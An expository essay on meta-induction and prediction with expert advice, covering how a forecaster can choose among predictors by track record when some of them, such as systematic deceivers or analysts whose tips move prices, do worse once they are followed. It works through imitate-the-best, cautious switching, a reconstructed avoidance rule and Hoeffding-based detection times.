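# Choosing among predictors by track record when some of them may be deceptive

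## The forecasting problem and the kinds of deceptive predictor

People who need forecasts mostly get them from someone else. An investor reads analysts, for example, and a farmer compares weather services. The person who needs the forecast (the *forecaster*) has to decide which sources (the *predictors*) to rely on, and how heavily. The most obvious evidence is each predictor's track record. Philosophers call relying on this evidence *meta-induction*, because it extrapolates from the past success of predictors in the way that ordinary induction extrapolates from past events. Computer scientists study nearly the same problem under the name *prediction with expert advice*. In both fields, some of the hardest cases are those where a predictor's accuracy changes once the forecaster starts relying on it, whether through deceit or for a more innocent reason.

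An investor subscribes to three stock analysts. Every morning each of them names a share to buy, and a tip counts as right if the share closes above the price a subscriber could get. The first analyst is right on 70% of days for a year, so the investor and several thousand other subscribers start buying on her tips. The price then jumps within a minute of every tip, the investor buys near the top of the jump, and the share closes below what he paid. The other two analysts, whom hardly anyone is following, do fine. He and the other subscribers switch to the second analyst, and the same thing happens again. After a few years all three analysts have decent records, but the investor, who has always followed the one with the best record, has lost money.

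A predictor's success can drop as soon as the forecaster favours it, even if nobody has lied. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives the stock market in a bubble economy as his example in *Metainduction* (2020). Influence can also have the opposite effect, and Feldbacher-Escamilla's *Epistemic Engineering* (2019) mentions stockbrokers so influential that making a forecast causes it to come true.

### The prediction game

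Thorn and Schurz (2012), in *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe the setting as a *prediction game*. It consists of an endless sequence of events, each with a value between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one), a finite set of predictors, and the forecaster. Each round runs as follows:

1. The forecaster consults the record, which contains every past event and every past prediction.
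2. The predictors announce their forecasts of the next event.
3. The forecaster, having seen those forecasts, announces its own.
4. The event happens, and everyone observes it.
5. Every forecast, the forecaster's included, incurs a loss, and the record grows by one line.

The forecaster moves last, so it can copy a predictor or average several. The predictors must therefore give their advice before they see how the forecaster uses it. This protects the forecaster less if it applies a fixed rule to a public record, because anybody can then work out in advance which predictor is today's *favourite*, meaning the one the forecaster follows or weights most. The game sets no limit on what predictors know, so some may be ordinary scientists and others may be clairvoyants with perfect foresight. The forecaster learns how each event turned out but cannot run experiments or ask for particular data.

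A *loss* is the penalty for one forecast, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The simplest choice is the absolute difference between the forecast and the event, so a forecast of 0.8 for rain has a loss of 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't. Another common choice is the squared difference, which gives the same forecast a loss of 0.04 or 0.64. A predictor's *success rate* is one minus its average loss so far. If forecasts must be yes or no, the success rate is the share of correct forecasts.

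The forecaster's *regret* toward a predictor is the forecaster's total loss minus that predictor's total loss. (Schurz's word for the same quantity is "attractivity", seen from the predictor's side.) Regret without further qualification means regret toward whichever predictor turns out best in hindsight. Here are four days of rain forecasts, with absolute loss and a forecaster who simply averages two predictors:

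| Day | Event | Predictor A | Predictor B | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (rain) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 (dry) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 (rain) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1 (rain) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Total loss | | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Success rate | | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The forecaster's regret toward A is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, or 0.15 a day. Its regret toward B is −0.6, since it did better than B.

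This definition measures regret against the forecasts A actually made. If A would have forecast differently had the forecaster been copying it, then copying A would not have saved 0.6. This hardly matters for two weather services, but it matters a lot for the investor, who has large regret toward each of his analysts even though following any one of them all along would have gone badly.

### Access-optimality and reliability

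A forecaster is *access-optimal* if, in the long run, its success rate is no lower than that of any predictor it can consult. The restriction to predictors it can consult is deliberate, because an oracle who keeps her forecasts to herself is no use to anybody. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, distinguishes two grades of access. With external access the forecaster sees a predictor's forecasts but need not understand where they come from. With internal access it understands the method and can run it. Deceptive predictors belong mostly to the external kind. A forecaster that runs a method itself, as a fixed calculation on past events, can check that nothing in the calculation depends on who is following it. (The event may still react, as the share prices did.)

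Access-optimality is weaker than *reliability*, which Schurz defines as success above some better-than-chance threshold. Suppose the events are tosses of a fair coin and no predictor has any foresight. Each will be right about half the time, and an access-optimal forecaster may do no better. If every predictor is right on only 30% of yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who is right on 30% is still access-optimal, even though reversing any one predictor's forecasts would give 70%. The forecaster can raise the standard to 70% by adding the reversal of each predictor to the pool as a separate predictor, but the standard still depends on which predictors are in the pool.

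Feldbacher-Escamilla separates absolute learning, where the forecaster's success rate climbs to 1, from the weaker goal of relative learning, where the forecaster stops trailing the best predictor. No forecaster can guarantee absolute learning without assuming something about the events. If each event lands at whichever end of the scale is farther from the forecast, the forecaster loses at least half a point every round, whatever it predicts. Relative learning is still possible in this case because the forecaster is compared only with predictors facing the same events.

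Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, points out that long-run convergence implies nothing about performance by any given date. He therefore also wants a bound on the average regret after each number of rounds, preferably one that shrinks quickly. Such a bound must depend on the number of predictors in the pool. An investor managing savings over ten years should care more about this bound than about long-run convergence.

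### Where meta-induction comes from

Meta-induction began as an answer to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can show, without circularity, that past patterns will continue. Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher of science, conceded the point in 1938 and argued only that induction will work if any method does. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he compares the user of induction to a patient whose physician can't promise that an operation will work, only that if there is any remedy, it is an operation. But induction would not be the best method if a clairvoyant could call every toss of a fair coin while the user of induction got half of them right. Schurz (2021), in *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction*, quotes Reichenbach's 1949 reply that we should let the soothsayer predict as much as he can, count his successes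 and, if the rate is high enough, infer by induction that it will stay high. Brian Skyrms objected in 1975 that this shows only how a user of induction could *recognise* a successful soothsayer, not that she could predict as well as he does. If the soothsayer stops being right once people consult him, she couldn't match his success by copying him.

Schurz set out to close Skyrms's gap, first in 2004 with a game of yes-or-no predictions. Schurz (2008) then argued, in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*, that some meta-inductive strategies come close to the best accessible predictor in any possible world. Littlestone and Warmuth, Vovk, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already developed much of the mathematics in the 1990s as the theory of prediction with expert advice. The philosophical aim explains why the literature on meta-induction has so many demons. A justification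 that held only in worlds without deceivers would assume something about the world, and would be circular again, so Schurz needed a rule that works even in worlds with them. Averaging predictions with weights that grow with regret is such a rule, provided that the loss function suits averaging, but copying the predictor with the best record is not.

### Kinds of deceptive predictor

Deceptive predictors differ in what they know, what they want, and what makes their forecasts change, so a defence against one kind may do nothing against another. The last three rows of the table describe honest predictors, included because a forecaster can easily mistake them for deceptive ones or be wrong about them in the same way.

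| Predictor | What it knows | What it is after | What it reacts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic deceiver | The coming event; who the favourite is | Nothing in particular: it follows a fixed switch | Being the favourite |
| Malicious predictor | At worst, the coming event and the forecaster's whole rule | The greatest total loss for the forecaster | Anything that affects the damage it can do, now or later |
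| Strategic predictor | Its own belief; how the forecaster scores | Weight with the forecaster | The way scores turn into weight |
| Honest, with a falsified record | Its own evidence | Accuracy | Nothing; someone else altered the record |
| Honest but unlucky | Its own evidence | Accuracy | Nothing |
| Honest but out of date | Evidence from conditions that have passed | Accuracy | Nothing, including the change in conditions |

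The *systematic deceiver*, a concept from Thorn and Schurz, is a clairvoyant that makes the worst possible forecast whenever it is the favourite and the best possible one otherwise. With yes-or-no events, its success rate equals the share of rounds in which it was not the favourite. If three of them take equal turns as favourite, each is right two times in three, which looks respectable. The investor's analysts produce much the same record without foresight, because in their case the price reacts. They also count as systematic deceivers, because the definition is about behaviour.

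A *malicious predictor* chooses its forecasts to maximise the forecaster's loss. It differs from the systematic deceiver, which gives perfect advice whenever it isn't the favourite, so that a forecaster who spreads its trust can benefit. A malicious predictor tells the truth only while the weight it gains will let it increase the forecaster's loss later by more than the good advice reduces it now.

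A malicious predictor controls only its own forecasts, so it is weaker than the adversary in much of the learning literature, who controls the events themselves. Feldbacher-Escamilla gives the example of spam filtering, where the senders write the messages and want those that pass the filter to be spam. A malicious predictor can do no direct harm if the forecaster gives it no weight.

A *strategic predictor* wants influence and doesn't much care whether the forecaster does well. Suppose it thinks rain is 70% likely, and the forecaster scores each prediction by its absolute difference from the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it reports 0.7, its loss is 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.42. If it reports 1, its loss is 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.30. It therefore scores better on average by claiming to be certain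 when it is only 70% confident. Sterkenburg notes this defect of the absolute loss. According to Schurz, Reichenbach already knew a version of it in 1938, namely that under this kind of scoring, the best policy for independent events of fixed frequency is always to predict the more frequent event. Because the scoring causes the exaggeration, the forecaster can remedy it by changing the scoring, a remedy that the victim of a malicious predictor lacks. The exaggeration is harmless if the forecaster only needs a yes or a no, since it would have rounded 0.7 up to 1 anyway.

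With a *falsified record*, the predictor may be honest, and the deceiver is whoever keeps or passes on the history. The prediction game rules this out by construction, since the forecaster observes every event and every forecast. Schurz (2012), in *Meta-induction in epistemic networks and the social spread of knowledge*, states explicitly that the optimality of meta-induction presupposes that objective records of success are available to all. A forecaster who arrives late has to take the earlier rounds on trust. Suppose someone credits a coin-flipper with 90 right answers in 100 rounds that never took place, while a competitor with a true rate of 65% has an accurate record. Even if the forecaster scores every later round correctly, the coin-flipper will stay ahead for about 167 more rounds. Starting a new record on arrival removes the false history but also discards any true history.

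The remaining predictors have nothing wrong with their motives or their records. Bad luck alone can make one of them look like a systematic deceiver, and in a large pool it usually will. If 100 predictors guess at ten coin tosses, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one gets eight or more right. The forecaster then follows the predictor with the best record, which gets about five of the next ten right. Its accuracy drops just after the forecaster begins to follow it, as a deceiver's would, even though it isn't reacting to anything.

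A good predictor can also hit a bad patch just when the forecaster is following it. So can a method that has gone out of date, such as an analyst's rule of thumb that suits a rising market. A long rise makes the analyst the favourite, so the forecaster is likely to be following that analyst when the market turns. In both cases, the drop would have come even if the forecaster had been following someone else. But a forecaster who has followed the favourite without a break since its promotion hasn't seen how it would have done unfollowed during that time, and so can't distinguish these cases from deception using the favourite's record alone.

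## Following the predictor with the best record

The simplest way to use track records is to copy whoever has the best one. Philosophers call this rule *imitate-the-best*, and computer scientists call it *follow-the-leader*. In the version that Thorn and Schurz give, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first round, put the predictors in a fixed order and make the first of them the favourite.
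2. In each round, announce whatever the favourite announces.
3. After the event, update every predictor's success rate.
4. Keep the favourite unless another predictor's success rate is now strictly higher. In that case, switch to the predictor with the highest rate, and if several share it, to whichever comes first in the order.

The forecaster never has to blend forecasts, so the rule works for yes-or-no questions as well as for graded ones.

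### When one predictor stays ahead

Suppose that from round n_B onwards one predictor, B, always has a strictly higher success rate than any other. Then after n rounds the forecaster's success rate is at most n_B/n below that of the best predictor. This is because the forecaster copies B after round n_B and has the same losses, so their scores can differ only in the first n_B rounds, by at most one point per round.

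If the investor's best analyst takes a permanent lead after 100 trading days, the bound on the shortfall is 0.4 after 250 days (about a year), which guarantees very little, and 0.04 after ten years.

The forecaster falls further behind the leader only when the lead changes, because it copies its old favourite's mistake before switching, one round too late. While the favourite keeps the lead, the forecaster and the leader incur the same losses, so the gap between them doesn't change. When a rival overtakes, the gap grows by at most the loss of that one round. The forecaster's regret is therefore never more than the number of times it has changed favourite.

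This count also covers some games in which nobody leads for good. Imitate-the-best is access-optimal as long as the share of rounds in which the favourite changes shrinks towards zero. Schurz's condition, that the success rates settle into a stable order, is stricter than necessary. If two honest weather services are each independently right on 70% of days, the lead will pass between them for ever, but less and less often, with about 8 changes in the first 1,000 days and about 26 in the first 10,000. After 10,000 days, the forecaster's success rate is typically no more than about 0.003 below that of the better service.

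The rule does best when one predictor is never wrong. Feldbacher-Escamilla analyses a related rule for yes-or-no questions. Among the predictors with no mistakes so far, the forecaster follows the one that comes first in the order. Each error by the forecaster eliminates at least one predictor, so with m predictors, one of them perfect, the forecaster makes at most m − 1 errors, even if all the others are deceivers. Imitate-the-best has the same bound in this case, because the predictors with the highest success rate are exactly those without a mistake.

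Without a perfect predictor, the forecaster can't tell whether today's leader will still lead next year, so it never knows n_B. In *Wise Crowds, Clever Meta-Inductivists*, Thorn calls the assumption of a lasting best predictor "rather strong".

### Two systematic deceivers

Let A and B both be systematic deceivers, wrong whenever they are the favourite and right otherwise. The forecaster starts with A.

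| Round | Favourite | A | B | Forecaster | Right so far (A–B) | Next favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | wrong | right | wrong | 0–1 | B |
| 2 | B | right | wrong | wrong | 1–1 | B (tie) |
| 3 | B | right | wrong | wrong | 2–1 | A |
| 4 | A | wrong | right | wrong | 2–2 | A (tie) |
| 5 | A | wrong | right | wrong | 2–3 | B |
| 6 | B | right | wrong | wrong | 3–3 | B (tie) |

After six rounds, A and B have three right answers each and the forecaster has none. The forecaster has changed favourite three times and its regret is 3, so here each change added the full point to its regret. Averaging the two forecasts would have given an absolute loss of 0.5 in each round, or 3 in total, the same as either predictor's loss.

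A different tie rule wouldn't help. The version in *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) resolves every tie in favour of whichever predictor comes first in the order. The forecaster would then return to A after rounds 2, 4 and 6, and the totals would still be 0, 3 and 3.

With m deceivers, only the favourite is wrong in each round, so their average success rate is (m − 1)/m, while the forecaster's is zero. Under imitate-the-best, the deceivers are the favourite almost equally often, so in a pool of ten each is right about 90% of the time. Adding more deceivers improves their records without helping the forecaster.

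Adding an honest predictor helps less than one might expect. Suppose a weather service that is right on 70% of days joins A and B. Whenever it leads, both deceivers are right every day and their success rates rise. Whenever a deceiver leads, it is wrong every day and its success rate falls. All three success rates converge to 70%. Since a deceiver is wrong only when it leads, A and B must each lead on 30% of days. The forecaster follows the honest service on the remaining 40% and is right on 70% of those, or 28% of all days. Following the honest service every day would have made it right on 70%. The theorem doesn't apply, because the deceivers keep catching up and the honest service never leads permanently.

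### Switching only for a clear lead

A natural fix is to ignore small leads. In the epsilon-cautious variant, which goes back to *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*, the forecaster switches to a rival only if its success rate exceeds the current favourite's by more than a margin ε, say 0.1.

This works against rivals that swap the lead for reasons unconnected with the forecaster. Suppose A and B were right and wrong in the table's pattern by coincidence, and would continue that way whichever one the forecaster followed. A forecaster using plain imitate-the-best would still be wrong in every round. But the lead is never more than one right answer, so after eleven rounds the success rates differ by at most 1/11, which is less than 0.1. The cautious forecaster is wrong eleven times, then stays with B permanently and is right about half the time.

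In exchange, the forecaster might stay forever with a predictor that is worse than the best by up to ε. The guarantee no longer requires one predictor to stay in the lead. Thorn and Schurz describe it as holding for games with a finite set of "ε-best" predictors.

Real deceivers defeat the cautious forecaster too, because they keep deceiving it after it stops switching. If it settles on B, B is wrong in every round until A's lead exceeds the margin. With ε = 0.1, a forecaster that changes favourite at round 1,000 will change again about 220 rounds later, and each stay is longer than the one before. Between rounds 1,000 and 10,000 it changes favourite about eleven times, and all 9,000 of its forecasts are wrong. A larger margin makes changes rarer, but the forecaster makes more wrong forecasts before each one. With a margin of 1 it would never switch from A, so A would always be wrong and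 B always right.

### Why every one-favourite rule fails

The same thing can happen under any rule that has the forecaster copy exactly one predictor in each round. It might choose by success over the past month, by the longest unbroken run of right answers, or by something much more elaborate. The argument against all such rules runs like this:

1. The rule and the public record together determine the next favourite.
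2. The deceivers apply the same rule to the same record, so they know who it is.
3. The favourite makes the worst possible forecast and the others make perfect ones.
4. The forecaster copies the favourite and loses a full point.

After n rounds the forecaster has lost n points. The m deceivers have lost a total of n points between them, so at least one has lost no more than n/m. The forecaster's regret relative to that deceiver is at least n(m − 1)/m, which is half a point per round with two deceivers and more with a larger pool. This bound grows in proportion to n, so the gap in success rates never shrinks to zero.

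In the prediction game, the forecaster sees the day's forecasts before making its own, but it can still be wrong every time even if it uses them to choose its favourite. The deceivers couldn't work out that choice from the record alone, but one predictor might always forecast 1, another might always forecast 0, and events might always contradict whichever forecast the forecaster copies. One of the two predictors would then be right in each round, so at least one would have been right in at least half the rounds. Choosing the favourite at random helps only if neither the predictors nor the events can respond to the random choice.

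So no one-favourite rule is access-optimal in every game. This includes rules for detecting and excluding deceivers, such as the one Schurz develops in *Hume's problem solved* (2019), as long as the forecaster copies exactly one predictor in each round. This is a worst-case result. Each rule fails in some game, but it may do perfectly well in all the games a particular forecaster ever plays.

### Do deceivers have to be clairvoyant?

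Systematic deceivers would have to know every event in advance, so one might reasonably object that none exist. Schurz answers that nobody can exclude clairvoyance a priori, so a justification of induction has to allow for it. That is a good answer to Hume, but an investor who only wants to choose an analyst could ignore the possibility of clairvoyance.

A better answer for the investor is that the failure doesn't depend on foresight. Suppose each of m predictors is right with probability p when it isn't the favourite and with some lower probability q when it is. The favourite does worse than its rivals and soon loses the lead, so the predictors take roughly equal turns. In the long run each predictor has a success rate of p − (p − q)/m, while the forecaster, who always follows the favourite, has a success rate of q. The gap between them, (p − q)(m − 1)/m, doesn't shrink with time. Clairvoyant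 deceivers are the extreme case, with p = 1 and q = 0.

| Predictors | m | p | q | Each predictor's success rate | Forecaster's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant deceivers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary experts who reverse their forecasts when followed | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Honest analysts whose tips move the price | 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The experts in the second row need only ordinary skill and an intent to mislead, because anyone who can be right on 70% of yes-or-no questions can be wrong on 70% of them by giving the opposite answers.

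The tips of the analysts in the third row can go wrong when many people follow them, even if the analysts have no bad intentions. Suppose a share opens at 100 and an analyst correctly judges that it is worth 102. If few people follow her, a subscriber buys at 100, the share closes at 102, and the tip was right. If thousands follow her, the price jumps to 104 before the subscriber can buy, the share still closes at 102, and the tip was wrong. Schurz's example of a bubble economy plausibly works the same way over a longer period, with popular recommendations pushing prices to levels that can't last. Similarly, if most drivers take the route that one traffic service names as the fastest, it fills up, while the routes recommended by other services stay clear.

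These cases depend on conditions that the clairvoyant version doesn't. One small investor's orders don't move a price, so his favourite analyst's accuracy falls only if many other people follow her too. That is likely if they all choose from the same published ranking, and much less likely if he keeps a private one. Her accuracy also has to recover once her followers leave. If it stayed low, her record would fall behind and the investor would not return to her, so he would suffer these losses once per analyst instead of for ever.

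The 0.2 shortfall in the third row also overstates what the investor could have gained, because whichever analyst he and the crowd followed would have been right only 40% of the time.

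## Testing whether the leader predicts worse when it is followed

Systematic deceivers and the investor's analysts both predict badly on the days when they are followed and well on all the others. Someone who uses imitate-the-best never finds this out, because a predictor's overall success rate mixes the two kinds of day. But the record shows who the favourite was each day, so a forecaster can compare a predictor's success on the two kinds of day. In *Hume's problem solved*, Schurz bases a rule called ITBN on this comparison, in which the forecaster detects the deceivers, excludes them, and imitates the best of the rest. ITBN is still a one-favourite rule, so it can't be access-optimal in every game, but it does far better than imitate-the-best in some games with deceivers.

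### The avoidance rule

The forecaster keeps two *conditional success rates* for each predictor. The *followed rate* is the fraction of predictions it got right in rounds when it was the favourite, and the *unfollowed rate* is the same fraction for all other rounds. Suppose an analyst was the favourite on 100 of the last 250 trading days. She was right on 40 of those days and on 105 of the other 150. Her followed rate is 0.40 and her unfollowed rate is 0.70, a drop of 0.30 when she is followed.

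The avoidance rule below is a reconstruction from Schurz's idea. His own version may use a different test and handle exclusion differently.

1. After each event, update both rates for every predictor.
2. Class a predictor as a deceiver if the forecaster has followed it for at least 38 rounds and its followed rate is at least 0.2 below its unfollowed rate.
3. Follow the predictor with the highest overall success rate among those not classed as deceivers.
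4. Keep recording the forecasts of excluded predictors, and readmit a predictor if its drop shrinks to less than 0.2.
5. If no predictor is left, use a fallback, such as the average of all the forecasts.

Comparing the followed rate with the overall success rate would hide deceivers that are the favourite most of the time. If the forecaster follows the analyst on 90% of days, the analyst's overall rate is 0.43, only 0.03 above her followed rate.

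Readmission is harder than step 4 suggests, because an excluded predictor's followed rate can't change while nobody is following it. A systematic deceiver stays out, since it is right in every round after its exclusion and its drop only grows. But an honest predictor can also stay out for good. Suppose a predictor with a true accuracy of 0.6 has bad luck and gets only 14 of its 38 followed rounds right, a followed rate of 0.37. Its unfollowed rate will settle near 0.6, so the drop will stay at about 0.23.

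The forecaster can fix this by giving excluded predictors more trials at increasingly long intervals. It might follow each one for another 38 rounds after round 1,000, round 2,000, round 4,000 and so on. The unlucky predictor would typically get about 23 of the next 38 right, which would raise its followed rate to 0.48, enough for the forecaster to readmit it. Following a deceiver would waste 38 rounds per trial, but the ten trials held by round one million would take up only 0.04% of all rounds.

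Step 5 matters when the pool contains only deceivers. With A and B from the previous section, the forecaster makes 76 wrong forecasts and then has no predictor left to follow. Copying either one again would restart the deception. If the forecaster averages their forecasts instead, it loses at most half a point per round, as long as A and B are never both wrong in the same round.

### What the rule guarantees

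The avoidance rule is measured against the best predictor it hasn't excluded, rather than the best in the whole pool, which is the benchmark for imitate-the-best. If exclusions eventually stop and one of the remaining predictors takes a permanent lead over the others, Thorn and Schurz's theorem for imitate-the-best applies to the smaller pool, and the avoidance rule's shortfall against the best remaining predictor shrinks to zero.

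The reconstructed rule also guarantees something when nobody leads for good. Take an honest predictor H that stays in the pool and whose success rate settles at some value h. The argument has three steps:

1. Whenever the forecaster follows another predictor, that predictor's overall success rate is at least as high as H's.
2. Its followed rate is less than 0.2 below its unfollowed rate, or the forecaster would have excluded it. Since the overall rate is an average of the two, the followed rate is also less than 0.2 below the overall rate.
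3. So in the rounds in which the forecaster follows it, the predictor's success rate is at worst about h − 0.2.

In the long run, then, the forecaster trails H by at most 0.2. (The argument ignores predictors that the forecaster has followed for fewer than 38 rounds, and the rounds it spent on predictors it later excluded, but these become a negligible share of the total.)

In the earlier pool of two systematic deceivers and a weather service that is right on 70% of days, imitate-the-best was right on 28%. Under the avoidance rule, the forecaster follows the deceivers, A and B, for 38 days each before excluding them. It then stays with the weather service, provided bad luck doesn't get the service excluded too. After 1,000 days the forecaster has been right on about 647, and its success rate is climbing towards 70%.

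A and B have each been wrong on only 38 days, a success rate of 96%. The forecaster's regret toward each of them is about 315 and grows by 0.3 a day. The forecaster is clearly not access-optimal, but this may not be a real loss.

If the only alternative was to copy A, the forecaster would have done worse by taking it. A would have been wrong every day, and the forecaster would have scored 0 instead of 647. A's 962 right answers depended on the forecaster not following it.

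Excluding a predictor that does worse when followed can be a real loss if the forecaster's own use of it doesn't cause the drop in accuracy. Once others have stopped following one of the investor's analysts, he could buy on her tips without moving the price. If he excludes her because everyone else has, he needlessly gives up a good source.

The avoidance rule also makes the forecaster less accurate if it could have blended forecasts. Suppose the pool has ten clairvoyant deceivers and the weather service, and events are yes or no. The rule eventually excludes every deceiver because none can be trusted when followed alone. That leaves only the weather service, with an average loss of 0.3. But on any day only the favourite among the deceivers is wrong, and the other nine forecast perfectly. Averaging all eleven forecasts gives a loss of at most about 0.12, and a majority vote would be right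 every day.

### How long detection takes

The forecaster has to follow a suspect for a while before a drop means anything, and it pays for the suspect's mistakes in the meantime. To see how long this takes, suppose it already knows that the suspect's unfollowed rate is p. If following makes no difference, the suspect will also be right with probability p in each followed round, and the question is how far its average could fall below p by chance. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the probability of an average over n independent rounds falling at least t below p is at most

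exp(−2nt²).

To keep this below 5%, n must be at least ln(20)/(2t²). For a drop of 0.2, this is 2.996/0.08 = 37.4, so 38 rounds are enough. The inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including the losses of graded forecasts.

Testing for those 38 rounds limits the risk of wrongly flagging an honest predictor, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecaster catches a deceiver. If following lowers a suspect's accuracy by exactly 0.2, the observed drop will fall below the 0.2 threshold about half the time. To keep both kinds of error under 5%, the forecaster can lower the threshold to 0.1 and follow the suspect for 150 rounds. That number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for every possible distribution of losses. For yes-or-no forecasts and a suspect whose accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the usual normal approximation gives about 62 rounds.

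In practice the forecaster also has to estimate p. If it has 200 unfollowed rounds for this, it needs 47 followed rounds to reach the 5% level for a drop of 0.2. If it collects both kinds of round at the same pace, it needs 75 of each.

The avoidance rule checks every predictor after every round, and repeated checks give chance more opportunities. As long as the margin stays at 0.2 and the checks start at round 38, this does no harm. Long averages stray less than short ones, and a stronger form of Hoeffding's inequality covers all the later checks with the same 5%. (This assumes that the suspect's accuracy is constant and that the forecaster knows it.)

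But a fixed margin is inefficient. A forecaster would like to catch a huge drop within a few rounds and still be able to catch a small one later, which it could do by letting the margin shrink as the record grows. If it excludes a predictor as soon as the drop is significant at the 5% level, however, each check adds a risk of a false alarm, and the forecaster will eventually exclude every honest predictor, although this may take a very long time.

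To correct for repeated checks, the forecaster can use a stricter significance level for each one, such as 0.05/(n(n + 1)) for the check after n followed rounds. These levels never add up to more than 5%, however many checks there are. The table shows how many followed rounds each method then needs if the forecaster knows the unfollowed rate.

| Drop | Rounds with a margin fixed in advance | Rounds with a shrinking margin |
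|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.3 (the investor's analysts) | 17 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 166 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 821 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 3,908 |

Halving the drop multiplies the number of rounds by four or a little more. With about 250 trading days in a year, an investor could detect a drop of 0.3 within a month or a few months, while a drop of 0.05 would take between two and sixteen years. These figures are for testing one predictor. With 20, the forecaster has to divide the 5% among them, which raises the 166 rounds to 209 for each.

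### Why honest leaders look guilty

All these calculations assume that the unfollowed rate is a fair estimate of the predictor's accuracy. The rate usually overstates the accuracy of a predictor that has just become the favourite, because luck helped it get there.

Suppose a forecaster watches 20 honest predictors for 50 rounds before choosing one. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The standard deviation of a success rate over 50 rounds is about 0.07, and the best of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader's success rate will be about 0.73. Once the forecaster follows the leader, that rate falls back to 0.60, even though the leader is honest.

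Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes the test more likely to show a drop even if the leader's accuracy hasn't changed. The chance of seeing a drop of 0.2 over the leader's next 38 rounds is about 20% if the forecaster compares them with the leader's record, but would be about 1% if it compared them with the leader's true accuracy of 0.6. Excluding this leader also promotes the runner-up, whose record overstates its accuracy too.

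The bias is larger in larger pools. With 100 predictors, the leader would show about 0.77. The bias shrinks as the record grows, and after 1,000 rounds the best of the 20 would show only about 0.63. It is also smaller if the predictors differ in skill, because the lead is then more likely to come from skill.

Hard days can also cause a false alarm. Suppose an honest weather service is right on 90% of settled days and 50% of changeable ones. If it leads mainly during changeable spells, it will be much less accurate when followed than when not followed. Rivals could cause this deliberately if the track records are close and they can tell what kind of day is coming, by taking the lead before settled days and dropping back before changeable ones. The forecaster would then exclude the honest service and keep the rivals that manipulated the test.

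### A fair comparison

One correction is to compare the leader with the other predictors on the same days. If everyone does worse while the leader is the favourite, the days were probably hard. This helps account for the changeable spells, but not for luck. Only the leader was selected for being lucky, so its success rate will fall while its rivals' rates stay where they were.

To remove the luck, the forecaster has to discard the rounds that made the predictor the leader and count only the later ones. But it has followed the leader in all of those, so it has no unfollowed rounds for comparison. To get some, it must sometimes not follow the leader.

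The cleanest test is for the forecaster to pick the two best predictors, then toss a coin before each round and follow one on heads and the other on tails. After about 150 rounds, it has followed each of them about 75 times and ignored each about 75 times, which is enough to test both for a drop of 0.2 at the 5% level each. The comparison uses only rounds after the two were picked, so the luck that made them leaders doesn't bias it. Hard days and gradual changes in skill are equally likely to fall in rounds when a predictor is followed as in rounds when it is ignored, and rivals can't influence the coin. The forecaster gives up some accuracy by following the runner-up half the time, but the loss is small if the runner-up is nearly as good.

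The forecaster should announce the result of each toss before the predictors make their forecasts, so that a deceiver knows whether it is the favourite and can time its deception. Secret tosses would protect the forecaster from this while they were in use, but the deceiver would then behave alike on heads and tails. The forecaster would see no drop in accuracy and couldn't tell whether it needed the protection.

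A deceiver that understands the test can behave well until the test ends. The forecaster gets good advice until then, so it may want to keep the test running, or at least not reveal when it will stop.

None of this works if the investor tests alone, because the crowd will keep buying on his analysts' tips however his coin lands. He needs days when the crowd couldn't follow the analyst for reasons unrelated to the quality of her tip, such as a technical fault that delayed her newsletter to most subscribers. If she was right on 70% of those days and 40% of the others, the crowd's buying probably caused the difference.

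He could also look at share prices instead of comparing success rates. If shares keep jumping on the analyst's tips before he can buy, and still close above their opening price, he can tell within days that she judges the shares correctly and that he is buying too late. Checking a suspected mechanism directly, when it can be observed, is much quicker than waiting for success rates to diverge.

### Staying below the threshold

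A predictor that knows the threshold can deceive the forecaster while keeping its drop just below 0.2. The record is public, so the predictor can calculate its drop after every round and give its best advice whenever the drop gets close to the threshold.

Suppose ten predictors are each right on 72% of days when unfollowed and 53% when followed, and an honest weather service is right on 70% of days. Each predictor's success rate drops by 0.19 when it is followed, so the rule never excludes it. If the ten take equal turns being followed, each is followed on a tenth of days and has an overall success rate of 70.1%, just enough to stay ahead of the weather service. The forecaster therefore follows the ten predictors almost all the time and is right on 53% of days, when it could have been right on 70% by following the weather service.

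The loss of 0.17 is close to the 0.2 that the guarantee allows. With more predictors of this kind, the loss could get even closer to 0.2. With only one, the forecaster would lose much less, because a predictor that is always followed can't maintain a good overall record by being right when it isn't followed.

Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would limit the possible loss from predictors like these to 0.05 per round. But the forecaster would then need 600 followed rounds to judge each one, even if it already knew their unfollowed rates. An investor would need 24 years to judge all ten one after the other. Applying the lower threshold after only 38 rounds would frequently exclude honest predictors. The best threshold depends on how long the game will last and how many honest predictors the forecaster can do without.

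A predictor can also deceive at full strength but rarely. Suppose an analyst is right on 70% of days, and reverses her tip on one in every hundred days on which the investor follows her. Her followed rate is then 69.6%. By Hoeffding's inequality he would need about 94,000 followed days, or some 370 years of trading, to detect a drop of 0.004. (A predictor that is honest for years and then turns for good is a different problem, because its long good record delays detection.)

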